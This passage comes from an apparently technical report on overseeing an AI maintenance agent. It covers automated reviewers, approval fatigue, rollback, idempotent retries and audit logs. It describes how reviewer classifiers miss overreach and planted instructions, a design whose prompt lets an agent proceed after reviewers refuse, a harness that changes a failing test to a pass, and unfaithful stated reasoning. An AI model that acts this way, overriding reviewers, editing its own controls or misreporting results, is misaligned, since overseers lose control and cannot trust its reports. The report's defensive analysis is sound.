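The adaptive gate needs the most caution. At a load of 0.5 on the paper's scale, it escalated 27.8% of decisions, compared with 37.1% for the fixed threshold. At 0.8, the figures were 2.8% and 7.2%. The gate therefore escalates least when staff are busiest, which is often during a large outage. The risk limits still apply then, but the paper doesn't report false remediations by load, so readers can't tell how many mistakes resulted from escalating less. The maintenance agent's owners could let load change the order of the queue but not whether an irreversible action must be escalated to a person.

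### Codex Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode

Two widely used coding agents now send many approval requests to a language model. In Codex, the reviewer is a second agent that acts only when the first asks to cross the sandbox's boundary, such as to reach a blocked website. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that the roles should be separate because the main agent is trained to finish its task and may treat an approval as another obstacle. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

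A refusal comes with a reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. OpenAI interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the retry goes through review again.

Claude Code's auto mode allows reading and most edits inside the project without review. For other actions, such as shell commands, a quick classifier gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower step reasons about the same material. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

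The two designs differ in what the reviewer sees. Codex's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the tool outputs, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that persuasive excuses from the agent and instructions planted in tool outputs can't reach the classifier. As a result, if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the ID from a query or made it up.

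| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, invented cases of overreach | 9.7% | |
| Auto-review, invented cases of planted instructions | 0.7% | |
| Auto-review, real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | |
| Auto mode, 1,000 invented data thefts | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode, 10,000 real tool calls | | 0.4% |

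These figures come from the two companies and can't be used to rank the products, because the tests differ. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

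*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test on operations work, reported much worse results. It used 128 requests that left the target, blast radius or risk unclear, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their cases are harder than ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. However, a maintenance agent might receive similarly vague requests about live systems.

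Anthropic later strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also commissioned a test of planted instructions, and all 720 attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode failed. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. The reviewer's effect is clearer in the same test's results for Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of the Claude results. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

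### Does the reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

The benefit of using a second model as a reviewer depends on how often it fails on the same actions as the agent. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong action 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of those. Then 0.5% of proposed actions are wrong and approved. If the reviewer catches only half because it misreads the evidence the same way the agent did, that rises to 2.5%.

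Language models fairly often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar mistakes than weaker ones, and that a shared developer increases the similarity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Choosing a reviewer from another developer may therefore help a little. None of these studies measured approval of an agent's actions, where the overlap could differ.

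Changing the evidence the reviewer sees seems more promising. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that flagged a faulty answer only after it could read the passages the answer was supposed to be based on. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to commands. The command `make clean && make` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container without network access and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

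When Wu and colleagues hid harmful behaviour inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of tasks under Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper also blocked 1.0% of matching tasks with harmless tools. Caper can't rehearse restarting a live replica or undo anything that has left the container, but the disk broker's list of files gives the engineer some of the same benefit.

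### When people stop reading the requests

Sending every request to a person avoids the reviewer model's blind spots but can create more work than one person can do in a day. Suppose an organisation has 40 maintenance agents, each running 96 times a day, and 5% of runs raise a request. That makes 40 × 96 × 0.05 = 192 requests a day, or one every seven and a half minutes around the clock. At three minutes each, they take 9.6 hours to review.

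People who get this many requests tend to approve them by habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of habit. In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share of testers who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Anthropic has an interest in auto mode doing well in this comparison, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects.

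Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the command would do. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run almost anything.

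*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Asking people to write their own rules didn't solve the problem of overreach.

| How participants decided | Overreach blocked | Requests seen | Time spent |
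|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Decided what a model passed to them | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote four standing rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan doesn't isolate the reason they approved more than the other groups did. An "ask" rule stops an unwanted action only if whoever is asked refuses it, so anything the maintenance agent's owners never want belongs outside the ceiling.

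### Reducing the number of requests

The table applies several remedies to the 192 daily requests, with invented assumptions about how well each would work.

| Remedy | Assumption | Person's time per day | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow new rule in the manifest | It covers half the requests | 4.8 hours | The rule allows too much |
| Hourly batches | Eight requests take eight minutes together | 3.2 hours | Delay, and a bad request hidden among similar ones |
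| An automated reviewer | It passes one request in ten to a person | About 1 hour | Dangerous actions it approves |
| Narrower approvals | Each covers one exact action | 9.6 hours or more | More requests and more fatigue |

When many harmless actions need review, it is usually best to adjust the boundary first. OpenAI advises adding a precise rule or a specific writable folder instead of teaching the reviewer to always approve them. A tighter sandbox can also reduce requests if it confines the agent's mistakes to a disposable copy, because the agent can then work freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cautions that automatic approval inside a sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration. This kind of sandbox suits coding agents better than the maintenance agent, whose restarts affect a live service.

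Narrower approvals limit the damage from each mistake but don't reduce reviewers' workload. OpenAI lets its developers approve a type of action for a whole session, which saves time but has the drawbacks of any approval that stays in effect (OpenAI, 2026). Batching works well for low-risk requests that can wait an hour, but it would be a poor choice for urgent or irreversible ones.

The remaining requests have to fit the time people have to review them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if the engineer can carefully review 40 requests a day, the owners should send the 40 for which review saves the most expected cost, after allowing for the engineer's own errors. In that paper, the program decides the rest itself. For an agent with real permissions, the other requests should go to the automated reviewer if they are reversible. If they aren't, they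 should expire and be treated as refused.

An approval request can also help the reviewer by showing the action's consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether the user could undo the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that shows the combined effect of the new action and earlier ones. Reviewers who used this screen decided faster than those who used a detailed log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

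The owners can also test how carefully they review requests. Once a week, the disk broker could send the engineer a test request that is obviously wrong, such as emptying the cache on all 20 replicas at once, and discard it whatever the answer. If engineers keep approving these tests, the owners should cut the number of requests before they rely on another approval.

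## Automated remediation with checks and rollback

An agent can make a fault worse even when it has permission for a repair and an engineer has approved it. For example, restarting replica 14 interrupts any customers it was still serving, and the replica may come back with the same fault. A repair therefore also needs rules for what happens before and after it.

### A repair as a contract

One way to set these rules is to write a contract for each repair. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of automated IT operations, recommend contracts that state what must be true before the action, what should be true afterwards and how to undo it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a broader contract for each level k of an agent's autonomy:

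C<sub>k</sub> = (T<sub>k</sub>, R<sub>k</sub>, G<sub>k</sub>, U<sub>k</sub>, B<sub>k</sub>)

T is the set of tools the agent may use, R is the evidence it must collect first, and G is the set of checks it can't bypass. U covers gradual rollout, rollback and record-keeping, and B sets budgets for time, cost and risk. This is a design template, and nobody has yet tested all of it at every level.

For the maintenance agent, the constructed contracts for two repairs could look like this:

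| Part | Restart a replica | Clear a full disk |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed action | Restart one replica, numbered 1 to 20 | Move the files in one cache folder to a backup disk |
| Precondition | The replica fails the broker's health check | The disk is over 95% full and the backup disk has room |
| Saved state | The current process's start time | The list of files and the files themselves |
| Execution | Restart broker | Disk broker |
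| Outside check | A new process serves a customer page three times | The disk has free space and the page loads |
| Rollback | None; traffic stays away until the replica passes its checks | Move the files back |
| Stop | After three failed repairs of the same fault | After three failed repairs of the same fault |

The disk broker used to delete these files, so every request went to an engineer. Moving them frees the same space and can be undone, so an automated reviewer could now decide on these requests. A restart can't truly be rolled back because the replica loses whatever it held only in memory.

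The rules for stopping automated remediation need as much care as the actions it takes. Bilal and colleagues point out that their procedure is guaranteed to end only if its counters keep rising towards fixed limits. If the model keeps returning an empty plan without using any budget, the procedure could loop indefinitely.

### A fixed catalogue or a shell

The owners could give the agent either a fixed catalogue of such contracts or a shell, which runs any command. A shell allows for useful repairs that nobody listed in advance. However, a program can easily count restarts when "restart" is a named action, but it can't reliably tell whether an arbitrary script will restart something, or generally work out how to undo the script.

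*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's repairs of the same faults with and without restrictions on its actions. The restricted model could use only five types of action: restarting a service, draining its traffic, shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the request rate and restoring an earlier configuration. The unrestricted model recovered the system in 64.0% of trials and degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. With the restrictions, it recovered the system in 78.0% of trials and degraded 14.2% of healthy services. Restricting the model made its repairs safer and more successful, although the test covered only five types of fault.

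Reports about coding agents, which usually have a shell, also suggest caution. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that found 547 confirmed safety failures in 16,586 reported issues. Over 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting something up. These reports don't give a failure rate because they leave out successful repairs.

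There is much less evidence about agents that repair live services. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems based on language models and found that 14 only gave advice and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes: Nissist carries out actions that its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers, and STRATUS can undo its repairs. Neither has evidence from a controlled comparison in production. The best production evidence in the survey comes from Narya, an older system that doesn't use a language model. It predicts failures and takes a few preventive actions to protect virtual machines. A fifteen-month comparison measured its results directly, which was possible largely because Narya could take so few actions.

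For a live service, a catalogue of reviewed repairs is a better starting point than shell access. An agent could still use a shell on a disposable copy of the service to look for new repairs, and the owners could review any that work and add them to the catalogue.

### Undoing a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe an agent system for repairing services that run on Kubernetes. Its detection and diagnosis agents can only read, a mitigation agent makes changes and an undo agent reverses them. The system scores the severity of a state s as

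μ(s) = w<sub>1</sub>A + w<sub>2</sub>V + w<sub>3</sub>L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service promises, such as a maximum response time, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. A complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair is a transaction, a group of steps that the system keeps or cancels as a whole:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
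2. The mitigation agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest.

In one example from the paper, a service starts at severity 15. The agent stops the running copies, which raises the severity to 24, and then installs a faulty version, which raises it to 30. The undo agent then returns the severity to 15. When the new version works, the severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change.

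Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. They prove that no finished transaction leaves the severity above its starting value, as long as three assumptions hold:

- only one agent changes the system at a time;
- undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly;
- no transaction exceeds 20 commands.

Exact undo is the hardest of these to achieve. STRATUS rejects irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system's rules may miss some destructive commands, and that a simple undo may not work for application data or effects on outside systems.

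The guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between transactions. Customers also use the service during transactions, so they would experience the rise to severity 30. The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it, but a memory leak gets worse on its own. A repair can also pass if it clears two alerts but breaks something that no alert covers.

Even so, undo made a large difference to the results. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into running demonstration systems.

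| Approach | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retry without undoing the failed repair | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

The best competing agent solved six problems. Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because failed repairs had left the system in a worse state. The sample is small, but the difference between three and nine is large enough to take seriously.

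The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But it solved eight of those nine by restarting the failed parts of the service, which worked because the injected faults disappeared on a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

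### Rehearsing a repair in a simulation

GuardedAct, the system that Cai and colleagues built, tries to predict a repair's damage beforehand. It works in four phases:

1. It collects a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements.
2. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs from the five-action catalogue.
3. A simulator made of simple stand-ins for the services replays the last five minutes of measurements. It applies each repair and predicts the effects over 60 simulated seconds.
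4. A gate carries out the repairs that score well enough and sends the others to a person.

The predicted blast radius of a repair a is

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s|a)

where the sum covers services up to three links away, w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of the simulated minute for which the repair would degrade it. The gate then calculates a rollback confidence:

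RC(a) = 1 − (B(a)/B<sub>max</sub>) · (1 − r(a))

B<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r is a fixed score for how easily people can reverse that type of action. Restoring a configuration scores 0.90 and a restart scores 0.10. By default, GuardedAct carries out any repair with a confidence of at least 0.6.

Under this formula, restoring a configuration always scores at least 0.9, so it passes however much damage the simulation predicts. If a restart is the only proposal, its blast radius equals B<sub>max</sub> and it scores 0.10, so it goes to a person even if the predicted damage is tiny. The scores depend only on relative damage, so restarts with blast radii of 0.04 and 0.1 get the same scores as restarts with 0.4 and 1.0. In both cases, the gate carries out the one with the smaller radius. A fixed upper limit on the blast radius would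 prevent this.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They injected five types of fault, 100 times each.

| | Model acts freely | Fixed runbook | Catalogue only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
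| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

Collateral damage fell from 25.6% to 5.2%, and the catalogue alone accounts for more than half of that reduction. The simulation added about 8 seconds to each repair. GuardedAct sent 35% of repairs to a person, which none of the other methods could do. The paper doesn't explain who handled those repairs, and the average recovery time of about a minute is hardly long enough to include waiting for a real engineer.

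Raising the threshold reduced harm, but it also lowered the recovery rate and sent more repairs to people. At 0.3, GuardedAct recovered the system in 94% of trials and sent 5% of repairs to people, with a harm rate of 12%. At 0.9, the harm rate fell below 2%, but recovery fell to 65% and people received 80% of the repairs.

The stand-ins in a simulation of this kind replay old measurements and don't run the services' real code, so they may miss a timing error, lost customer sessions or a leak that takes an hour to matter. If the dependency map omits a link, the simulator predicts no damage along it. If the diagnosis identifies the wrong service, the repair may look harmless in the simulation, and GuardedAct may carry it out without fixing anything.

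### Repeated attempts under review

*STRATUS* uses severity to decide whether to keep a change. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) uses other agents to review each change before it is made. It corrects insecure settings on Linux servers, following detailed guides from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. An agent first sorts a scanner's findings, and a fixed filter excludes changes to disk partitions and file systems. A repair agent with shell access then proposes a fix. One reviewing agent judges whether the fix would work, and another judges its risks. If both approve, the repair agent carries it out and the scanner checks that finding again. Each finding gets up to three attempts.

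The best model fixed 110 of 150 findings (73%) on the largest test server, 98 of them on the first pass, nine on the second and three on the third. In early trials, two more passes usually fixed nothing further, so three is a reasonable limit for this task. On the smallest server, the same model fixed only four of 13 findings.

The outside scan is a strong feature because nothing an agent says can change its result. But it tests only whether a setting complies with the guide, so a server can pass even if its main application no longer works. Hamara and colleagues' list of future work includes checks that account for the server's own software.

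The limit on reviews has a serious flaw: it fails open. If reviewers reject the repair agent's plan three times, the published prompt instructs the agent to "proceed with your best plan using the execution tools". The agent can then make a change that its reviewers have repeatedly refused. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. When the maintenance agent reaches its review limit, it must take no action and escalate to a person.

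SHIELDS also has no formal rollback yet. A fix that fails the scan can leave changes behind, and the next attempt starts from them. The retries without undo that solved only three of the 13 AIOpsLab problems worked in much the same way. This did little harm in the SHIELDS tests, which used disposable virtual machines, but on a live server the changes could accumulate.

### When nobody knows whether an action worked

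Undo and retry both assume that the agent knows what happened. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment company takes the money, but the network drops its reply, so the agent sees only a timeout. The agent can respond in three ways:

- **Retry.** This is safe only if the payment is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. The usual method is to attach a unique key to the request. If the payment company receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result and takes no more money.
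- **Check.** The agent asks whether the payment exists before sending another. This requires a reliable way to look it up, and a slow payment might still appear just after the check.
- **Compensate.** If the customer has paid twice, the agent refunds one payment. A refund is a separate action that can also fail, and some effects, such as an email already sent, have no equivalent.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents handle such faults. It has 36 workflows and 36 faults in eight domains, including payments, databases, messaging and cloud services. Each workflow runs twice under the same conditions, once with a fault and once without. This separates agents that can't do the task from those that can do it but can't recover from the fault. The benchmark also records every effect on outside services, so it catches a double payment even if the final result looks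 correct.

The main study tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows. The fault was always a reply lost after the action had taken effect. Without the fault, the agents succeeded in 83.54% of 2,880 trials. When the same trials included the fault, the agents recovered in only 46.72% of those they had completed without it. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53.33% of their trials. Newer models did no better. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, simple retries recovered 21.48% of the cases the models could otherwise complete and caused duplicates in 58.44% of trials.

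The right response to a fault depends on when it occurs. Sah and colleagues tested this with the two newer models on four workflows that each make several changes. The figures are the share of otherwise successful trials that recovered.

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Reply lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys, where the service supports them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
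| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If nothing has changed yet, a simple retry works as well as anything else. If the action has finished, checking before retrying helps a great deal. The most difficult case is an action that stops halfway, where checking recovered only one of the four workflows. In another, Git had left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the agent had no suitable way to remove it. An agent that detects a half-finished change therefore also needs the catalogue to include a safe way to complete or reverse it.

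Keys helped only a little in the first tests because just three of the 12 workflows used services that supported them. When the researchers added support to all 12, recovery with the newer models rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, without any duplicates. This is strong evidence for fixing the service instead of relying on the agent to be careful. However, the study used simulated services, tested one fault at a time and covered only 12 distinct workflows, and the researchers added the check-first method after the main study.

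The maintenance agent has the same problem if the broker restarts replica 14 but its reply never arrives. In the constructed example, the harness attaches a key made of the replica, incident and attempt numbers. If the harness sends the same key again, the broker returns the recorded result. UndoBench builds its keys from the task and the request's contents, so two intended restarts of replica 14 would look like one. Including the attempt number avoids this. The broker has to save the keys to disk, or it would lose them in a crash. If it crashes during a restart, it can compare the replica's start time with the saved one to find out whether the restart took effect.

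### Limits on the repair loop

A loop that correctly repairs single faults can still turn a small problem into an outage. Suppose the example web service receives 1,500 requests a second and each replica can handle 100. A slow database then makes six replicas too slow to pass the broker's health check, although they are still serving customers.

| Replicas restarting | Replicas serving | Requests per second for each |
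|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 75 |
| 2 | 18 | 83 |
| 6 | 14 | 107 |

An agent without limits would restart all six unhealthy replicas. The other 14 would receive more requests than they could handle, and some would start to time out. Customers' browsers would repeat the failed requests, adding more traffic. The restarted replicas would load their data from the database and slow it further. On its next pass, the agent would find more unhealthy replicas and restart those too. Together the restarts would bring down the service, even though each one followed the rule for a single faulty replica.

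The owners prevent this with three limits, which the restart broker enforces:

| Limit | At the limit |
|---|---|
| No more than 2 of the 20 replicas restarting at once | The broker refuses another restart until one finishes |
| Three repair attempts for the same fault | The agent leaves that replica alone until a person resets the count |
| Fewer than 8 unhealthy replicas | At 8 or more, the broker refuses every restart and pages the engineer |

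The broker has to count restarts from every source, because a new release may be restarting replicas at the same time. It also stores the counts itself, since each run of the agent starts in a new container.

The limit of three attempts covers every kind of repair. Two failed restarts within an hour trigger an escalation, so a reviewer must approve the third attempt, such as clearing the disk. A restart that works briefly should still count as an attempt. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release gradually fills its memory. Restarting the service makes it faster for a while, but the problem returns until somebody rolls back to the previous release. The broker could therefore wait until the replica has stayed healthy for a day before automatically resetting the count.

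The agent stops at eight unhealthy replicas because that many are unlikely to fail independently. If each replica were independently unhealthy 5% of the time, which would be a high rate, the chance of finding eight or more unhealthy at the same check would be about three in a million. At 96 checks a day, that is roughly once in ten years. A shared cause is far more likely, such as a bad release, a slow database or a broken monitoring system, and restarting replicas one by one is unlikely to remove it. A limit of four would detect a shared cause sooner, but at the same failure rate it would also stop the agent about 1.5 times a day when there was no shared cause.

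This stop can also prolong an outage, because restarts clear some shared faults. If the owners want an automatic response in that situation, a separate program with its own tests should address a likely shared cause, for example by returning to the previous release.

### Why logs and alerts are untrusted input

Every repair starts from evidence that other people can influence. An alert can repeat text that visitors left in a web log, including any planted instructions. An attacker can also distort the evidence, for example by making a healthy replica look faulty. Bilal and colleagues treat this as a failure of the evidence, because distorted evidence could lead even a model that reasons perfectly to choose the wrong repair.

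One proposal is to rank sources by how much an agent may rely on them. Approved policies and verified configurations can justify an action, manuals and old incident reports can only suggest where to look, and text from outside needs independent support. Manuals also need dates, since instructions for an older version of a service can do harm. If sources conflict or important measurements are missing, the agent should refuse to act rather than assume the service is healthy.

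With a fixed catalogue, false evidence can at most trigger a permitted action, such as a needless restart. The broker's own health check catches many of these requests, but an attacker could make the replicas fail that check by overloading them with real traffic. The limits on simultaneous and repeated restarts then keep the repair loop from adding much to the damage.

### Repairs to the agent itself

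An agent that develops a fault of its own may restart, return to a known state or drop to read-only mode, but it must not change the controls that limit or monitor it. In the constructed example, the supervisor and launcher carry out the allowed repairs.

| Problem | Allowed response | Forbidden response |
|---|---|---|
| The harness hangs | Stop it and start a fresh run | Give the watchdog a longer time limit |
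| The agent's notes are damaged | Restore the last good copy | Edit the logs to hide the damage |
| The broker rejects the agent's login | Continue in read-only mode and alert the owners | Change the credential or use another one |
| The policy engine refuses a request | Record the refusal and escalate if necessary | Edit the manifest |

Read-only mode lets the agent keep reporting on the replicas while the owners investigate. Entering it is always safe as far as permissions are concerned, because the agent only loses some. Leaving it restores permissions, so the ban on self-widening requires that decision to come from outside the agent.

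Rolling back to "a known state" must not restore an old manifest, because earlier versions may contain permissions that the owners have since removed, such as the asterisk that let the agent restart a database. A damaged manifest fails the launcher's hash check, so the agent stays off until the owners restore the approved version.

The last row of the table is the easiest to get wrong, because to a program a refusal can look like any other error. If the maintenance agent tries to read the database's configuration file and gets "permission denied", a harness built to overcome errors might try another path or another account. Bilal and colleagues include any request beyond the agent's authority among the conditions that should stop a run. The harness can make this easier by giving the model different replies for different outcomes:

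| Reply | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|
| Failed before any change | Retry within the limits |
| Outcome unknown | Check, or repeat the request with the same key |
| Refused | Work without it, escalate or stop |

The policy engine worked correctly when it refused access to the file, so there is nothing to repair. If the agent needs that file for its job, the owners can add it to the manifest.

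## The audit record

When the policy engine refuses a request, nothing on the machine changes, so the owners learn of the attempt only if a program records it. The record's readers probably weren't watching the run and may be reading months later, so it makes sense to start from the questions they will ask.

In the constructed example, the maintenance agent restarts replica 14 during its noon run on 3 October. A customer complains that her shopping basket vanished at that moment, and an engineer has to find out why.

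| Question | Fields | Entry for the restart |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Time, action with all its arguments, result | 12:01:14; restart replica 14; new process running |
| Which run was it? | Schedule and run identifiers | 15-minute schedule, run 4127 |
| Which rules applied? | Manifest hash, matching rule, decision | Version 7; requests to the restart broker; allowed |
| Who authorised it? | Grant identifier, reviewer | Grant 83; the broker's health check, no person |
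| What had the model just read? | Hash of the last text sent to the model | Leads to the stored text |
| Did anything reverse it? | Rollback and its result | Not possible for a restart |

A refused request gets a record with the same fields, plus the reason for the refusal. Several refusals in a row may be the first sign that the agent is following a planted instruction.

An audit record can easily leave out an action's arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires a record of the requested action but not of details such as an email's recipient. A record of "restart a replica" that omits the number 14 would be just as unhelpful.

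Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted an attack in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check on the harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search on the safety-check field returned only the relevant one.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

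The harness handles every message, so it is the easiest place to write the log. But a compromised harness can omit entries or invent them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

Harness logs can also be unintentionally incomplete. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved records did not indicate that anything was missing.

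Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a second log outside the harness, which covered the harness's calls to the model and the processes and file changes on the machine. They compared the two logs to find entries that the harness had omitted or invented. Using rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading of the harness's record caught a smaller share: in a similar set, the best model reader noticed about half of the alterations, and groups of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37%.

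The second log needs to record both model calls and processes. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the log of model calls also showed a pass. The log of processes held the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

The maintenance agent's setup already includes the programs needed to keep an audit record. The policy engine records each decision, the proxy records the text sent to the model, and the broker records each restart. The agent can't write to any of these logs.

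This arrangement still misses any action that bypasses all three programs. Zhao proves, under a simple model of who can write what, that signing a log can't solve this, because the signed entries all remain valid when an action is left out. A compromised broker could also write false entries about its own restarts. The owners can detect some of these problems by comparing the broker's log with one kept by the system that carries out the restarts. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a stronger version in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key and publishes it in encrypted form for the agent's owner to find.

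### What Codex's own logs add

OpenAI distinguishes ordinary security logs from Codex's own logs in its account of how it runs Codex internally. An ordinary security log records that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection, but not what the user had asked for. Codex can therefore export its own events, which include the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and connections that the network proxy allowed or refused.

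Suppose a security log shows that a process deleted 400 files. This could be an attack, but the Codex log might show that the user had asked Codex to delete old test results and had approved the command.

At OpenAI, when a security tool raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads these events and gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a reason to escalate. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks requests, which helps it adjust the rules.

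Codex exports these events itself, so on their own they have the weakness Dai and colleagues describe. The two logs work best together, because the security log can show that part of the explanation in the agent's log is false.

### How far to trust the model's reasons

A model often gives a reason for its request, such as that replica 14 is timing out. This is useful to an investigator, but it may not be what led to the request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which biased prompts led models to write plausible reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. It concludes that audits based on such reasoning are unsound.

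The written reasoning still has some value. In its review of earlier work, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that such reasoning determines a model's answer much more on some tasks than on others. One study found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but it tested only one kind of misleading hint on one set of exam questions. A model can also appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor.

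*Position* (2026) describes a way to test a model's stated reason by changing the factor given as decisive. For the restart, the engineer could remove the timeouts from the stored text and run the model again several times. If the output still includes a restart request, the timeouts weren't the whole reason. This works only if the proxy kept the exact text and the same model is still available.

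Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records. They argue that its form varies between providers, it may contain private material, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. The maintenance agent's owners could keep a one-line reason, labelled as the agent's own words.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

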